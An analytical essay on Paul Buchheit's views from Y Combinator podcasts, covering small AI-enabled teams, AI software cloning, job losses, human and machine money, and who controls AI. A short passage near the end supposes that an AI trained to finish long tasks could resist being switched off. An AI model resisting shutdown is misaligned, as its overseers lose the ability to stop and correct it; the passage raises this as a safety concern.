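He told the story in Y Combinator's *AI Revolution*, a Lightcone episode recorded just after the retreat. The episode reminds listeners that applications for YC's first spring batch close on 11 February, so it dates from the first weeks of 2025. The transcript again identifies speakers only by number, and the labels sometimes switch to the wrong speaker mid-sentence. But the person who questioned Altman must be Buchheit, because he is the only one of the five speakers who isn't a host.

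### Small teams

Buchheit thinks AI has accelerated the trend behind YC. Twenty years earlier, YC's founders had noticed that a couple of smart young people could build a web application without raising a lot of money or hiring a large team. He thinks a handful of employees can now build a $12 million business. He also argues that AI makes it worth developing products that used to cost too much to build, which increases the number of possible businesses.

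The hosts said that companies in YC's two previous batches had grown by 10% a week on average, a rate that only the best one or two in a batch used to reach. At that rate, a company's revenue slightly more than triples over a twelve-week batch. The hosts didn't give the starting figures, though, and it is easier to triple a few thousand dollars than a few million. One host added that the fastest-growing companies were all selling AI agents (systems that carry out a task over many steps) to businesses under enormous pressure to adopt AI. Some of that growth may fade once the rush is over.

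Even if AI makes code much cheaper, the number of successful startups may not rise as fast. Developers also have to decide what to build and check that it works, and AI may speed up those steps less. Suppose developers write twice as much code but release only 25% more products. If customers' total spending stays flat, the average product earns 20% less. So Buchheit can be right that AI makes more products possible even if the typical new product does worse. His claim about small teams is more likely to hold, because a company can use AI to employ fewer people instead of writing more software.

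### What protects a software company?

Cheap code also helps a startup's competitors. By autumn 2026, software cloning (using AI to reproduce an existing program's functions quickly and cheaply) had become a craze. Koebler (2026) reported in *‘Reverse-Engineer Anything’ Is the New Wild West of AI* that cloned and modified programs were going viral and "might slopify everything".

In *Attack of the clones*, Alderson, a developer, describes building an alternative to Linear, a well-regarded project management program, in 20 prompts. Alderson chose Linear because readers kept insisting that AI could clone simple business software but not something that good. The clone was an experiment that Alderson never meant to release, so it wasn't tested by real customers, who would soon have found any mistakes.

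Brandon Thomas went further and released free versions of seven Adobe programs, including Photoshop, under the name ArtCraft. He reportedly used Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5. According to *Recreating Adobe* (Guadamuz, 2026), ArtCraft describes the programs as "clean-room" versions, built from public specifications and by watching how Adobe's software behaves, without copying its code. Nobody outside the project knows how much of the code Claude wrote and how much Thomas directed.

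The clean-room claim matters because copyright protects a company's code, but generally not what the code does. A rival who writes new code for the same functions may be within the law. Decompiling, which turns a finished program back into readable code, is legally riskier because the copy derives from the original. Companies were also protected by the years it took to rewrite a large program from scratch, but AI is eroding that protection.

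AI developers may protect some companies from having their products copied. Hawking (2026) reported in *Software Is Dead—Unless Anthropic Says Otherwise* that Anthropic was adding a rule that lets Claude build original games, or games in an existing genre, but not recreate a specific existing game. As reported, the rule covers only games, so it wouldn't help Adobe or Linear, and anyone it stops from copying a game can try another company's model.

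Buchheit did not discuss cloning in Y Combinator's episode. The closest remark about what protects a company, which appears to be his, was that "whoever can iterate the fastest wins" and that AI is an incredible tool for iterating. Speed helps a startup against a large, slow company, but much less against another startup that has the same tools and can copy each new feature about as fast as the first one adds it.

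The hosts, rather than Buchheit, listed other protections against cloning. Garry Tan named a trusted brand, data that nobody else has, and attention to customers whom big companies neglect. Another host said one founder considered his company's "eval set", a carefully labelled collection of correct answers for testing its AI agent, the most valuable thing it had built, more valuable than its code. An eval set protects against cloning better than speed does, because a rival who can watch what a program does still can't see the tests that made it reliable.

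One of the hosts gave an explanation that has held up less well. He said that ten or fifteen startups often competed for the same large contract, and that technically strong founders won even if they were poor at sales, because it was so hard to build a product that worked. As building gets easier, technical skill becomes less of an advantage and the ability to sell matters more.

Customers may also clone the software themselves. Tan mentioned that the payments company Klarna claimed it had stopped buying new business software and was replacing what it had with its own AI-written tools. A company that does this saves the subscription fee but has to fix bugs and security holes itself, so the approach makes the most sense for firms that already employ good engineers.

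YC has since become more interested in companies that are hard to copy for physical reasons. Eight of the 15 categories in its list of startup ideas for summer 2026 need hardware or a lot of capital, including farm robots and manufacturing on the Moon, according to The Next Web's *Y Combinator built its empire on software*. This is YC's position and not necessarily Buchheit's. It fits awkwardly with his argument that founders need less and less money, because a factory is harder to copy than software but takes more people and money to build.

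### Jobs

On the podcast, Tan answered the fear of job losses with a story about the economist Milton Friedman, who saw workers digging a canal with shovels and asked why they had no machines. Told that it was a jobs program, Friedman said they should use spoons. Buchheit agreed that the aim should be more wealth, not more work. He said that people had always found new work when machines took over the old, and gave the example of farming, which now employs perhaps 3% of people or fewer. (The transcript puts the historical share at 7%, presumably a mishearing of 70%.)

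But the move out of farming took generations, and many farmers kept farming while their children found other work. Buchheit likes to think ten years ahead, because that is roughly how long a successful YC startup takes to go public. If AI replaces an occupation in ten years, most of the people in it will still be of working age.

Tan gave the example of Jerry, a startup that had been losing as much as $10 million a year. It used GPT-4 to handle customer support, cut the support team and its budget by half, and became profitable. Buchheit called this a great example of how AI creates wealth. He's right, since Jerry's customers still get help and the company now has money for other things, but the support workers it cut may not get any of that wealth.

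Buchheit's longer-term answer is an economy with two kinds of money, an idea he says he has talked about for ten or fifteen years. "Machine money" would buy what machines can make, and technology would push those prices towards zero. He expects most people on Earth to have better medical care by 2035 than he and the podcast's hosts had in 2025. "Human money" would buy what people want from other people, like live music, and might be worth something like an hour of someone's time.

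This explains how people could still earn a living if AI could do almost everything, because some buyers will want a human even when a machine is just as good. But earnings would still be unequal. Everyone has the same number of hours, but a famous singer can sell one hour to 50,000 people at once, while many others would struggle to sell an hour to anybody. Cheap goods also don't help much with things in fixed supply, such as beachfront land in California, which was Tan's example.

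Buchheit said that trials of universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone, had produced mixed results, partly because people need guidance as well as money. He suggested that AI could act as a life coach for those who grew up without good advice.

Princeton computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor (2026) argue in *Why AI hasn’t replaced software engineers, and won’t* that there is already enough evidence to reject the idea that mass layoffs will follow once AI reaches some level of ability. They chose software engineering because AI's abilities are furthest along in that profession. They expect most other professions to be even safer, because few regulations stop companies from replacing programmers.

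Willison (2026), a programmer who recommended the essay, quotes some of its evidence. In March 2025, New York became the first state to add a box to its layoff notices for employers to tick if AI was a reason. The essay cites the first full year of notices, from more than 160 companies, to show that AI isn't causing mass unemployment. This evidence is fairly weak, because an employer who would rather not blame AI can leave the box empty, and a company that stops hiring beginners doesn't have to file a notice.

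The argument about other professions is also doubtful, because rising demand can protect jobs as well as regulation can. Suppose AI lets each programmer produce twice as much. If software gets cheaper and customers order twice as much of it, no jobs disappear, but if they order only 50% more, a quarter of the jobs disappear. People may want far more software, but they are unlikely to want more tax returns prepared. So accountants could lose more jobs than programmers despite being better protected by regulation.

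Buchheit forecasts that by 2033 AI will be able to stand in for many people who work over video calls. His forecast is about AI's capabilities, while Narayanan and Kapoor are arguing about how employers will use AI, so both views could be right. They differ more over AGI, because Buchheit takes seriously the possibility that it will displace all of a startup's work.

### Who gets the power

Buchheit's biggest worry about AI seems to be who will control it. In the August 2024 episode of Lightcone, he called AI the most powerful technology people have ever invented and said that its power could end up with the government or a few big technology companies, or that as much of it as possible could go to everyone. He called the first outcome "catastrophic for the human species" because individuals would have so little agency. Of the second, he asked listeners to imagine a world in which every person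 had an IQ of 200.

About six months later he described the same choice as a fork in the road, and thought we were moving towards the good path. He gave the modest examples that he can use an image generator to get a funny idea across despite having little artistic ability, and that someone who can't code can now make a basic app.

By this standard, the cloning craze is partly good news. One developer giving away replacements for seven Adobe programs is close to what Buchheit means by giving individuals more power, even though it is bad for investors in software companies, including him.

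In 2015, when the leading AI systems learned to play video games by trial and error (reinforcement learning), Buchheit and others at YC worried that AI would develop a drive to survive, as animals had, and wipe people out to protect itself. By 2025 he thought the danger had passed, because language models learn to predict text and have no drive to keep running once a task is done.

I'm less confident than that, if only because developers had already gone back to reinforcement learning. OpenAI used it to train o1, which came out months before the episode. An AI trained to finish long tasks could also resist being switched off without having an animal's instincts, because being switched off halfway would stop it from finishing.

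Buchheit supports open models because of his views on power. He calls them a "litmus test" for freedom and compares them to free speech. If people increasingly use AI to work out their ideas, whoever sets an AI's rules also influences which ideas people can develop, and freedom of speech is worth little without freedom of thought. Anthropic's rule about games is a mild example because it may be reasonable, but Claude's users had no say in it. People who run an open model on their own computers can usually remove such rules.

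The drawback is that this works for every rule, including those meant to stop people from using AI to hurt others, and a developer can't take back an open model once people have downloaded it. If everyone had the equivalent of a 200 IQ, criminals would have it too. Whether that is still better than leaving the power with a few companies depends largely on whether AI helps people defend themselves as much as it helps attackers.

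In 2024 Meta was the main supplier of open models in the United States, and Buchheit didn't want to depend on it. He thought Meta released its models partly because it was behind and wanted to weaken its competitors. He saw nothing wrong with that, but Meta might stop once its interests changed, so he called for a coalition of people who favor freedom and open source. By early 2025 he was emphasizing competition in general more, and counted at least six competing models, including one from Meta. Competition helps when one company's rules are too strict, but not if every company adopts the same rules. It also may not prevent a few companies from greatly influencing how people live, especially if billions of people follow Buchheit's suggestion to use AI as a life coach.
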